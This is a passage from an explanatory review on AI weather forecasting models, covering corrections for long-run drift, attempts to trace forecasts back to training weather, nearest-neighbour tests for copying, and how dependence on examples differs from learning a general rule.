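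Some edits corrected errors. In these runs, the model NeuralGCM broke down after about four months. Halving six columns of parameters that adjust the winds high in the atmosphere, and adding a pressure correction from the model's developers, allowed it to run for 5 to 11 years. In Pangu-Weather, an edit reduced the average cold bias after 60 days from 2.09°C to 0.78°C. But in ten-day tests, raising the temperature by a fixed amount after each step reduced the drift at least as much, so the edit may not have fixed the cause.

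Pangu-Weather's forecasts are smoother than real weather, and Pantiukhin and colleagues reproduced most of the drift's extra cooling by smoothing real weather maps before giving them to the model. The model's errors therefore grow when the input is less like the training data. Both a retrieval system and a learned rule that is accurate only for realistic weather would have this weakness.

### Tracing forecasts to past weather

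Nobody appears to have published an influence analysis of a global AI weather model. Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues (2026), in *FrED*, call the area unexplored and consider retraining tests impractical because they require too much computation. They instead searched for past floods that resembled Pangu-Weather's forecasts of 237 flood events, using both weather and land data. About 66% of the ten best matches came from the right country, compared with 51% when they used weather data alone. They note that this doesn't show which past events influenced the forecasts. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) explains rainfall forecasts using the past cases with the most similar representations inside the network. This comes closer to how the network works, but two cases can have similar representations even if one didn't affect the network's response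 to the other.

Sun and colleagues' work on the Dubai storm comes closest to a real test of influence, because they changed the rainfall in a whole class of training storms and observed the effect on one forecast. Influence functions could extend this to individual weather states. The calculation should be feasible because GraphCast has about a thousandth as many parameters as the larger of the two models Ruis and colleagues studied, although each weather state is much bigger than a document.

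An easier check for copying measures the distance from each output to its nearest training example. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* applies it to the storm generator StormGen. The generated storms were about as far from their nearest training storm as real storms left out of the training data were. Copied storms would have been closer. Storms made by moving recorded rainfall to a new place, a standard method in flood studies, were either near-duplicates of training storms or poor likenesses of real ones.

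This is a better check than Lehmann and colleagues' comparison of the nearest training state with the second nearest, because it uses unseen real storms as the baseline. But the result depends on how one measures the distance between storms, which the paper's supplement doesn't define. Like their test, this check can detect only whole copies, not recombination.

### Depending on examples and following a rule

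A model can depend heavily on particular examples and still compute by a rule. A straight line through two measurements, 3 at x = 1 and 5 at x = 2, predicts 21 at x = 10. If the second measurement were 5.1, the line would predict 21.9, so a change of 0.1 in one example changes the prediction by 0.9, even though the model applies one rule everywhere. Conversely, a forecast that always gives the average temperature for the date depends very little on any single past day, but contains no rule for how weather changes.

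Knowing which outputs a training example affects is more revealing than knowing how large its influence is. A document about a library's opening affects answers about that library, whereas a document that explains slopes affects answers to slope questions with quite different numbers, because the model has learned something from it that applies to all of them.

The same comparison would be possible with a weather model. If GraphCast stores cases, a past cyclone should mainly influence forecasts of cyclones of similar strength and structure. If it has learned how warm water strengthens storms in general, weak cyclones should also influence forecasts of strong ones. Removing the weak cyclones from the training data should then change the computation GraphCast uses for both weak and strong cyclones, as well as its forecasts of storms similar to those removed.
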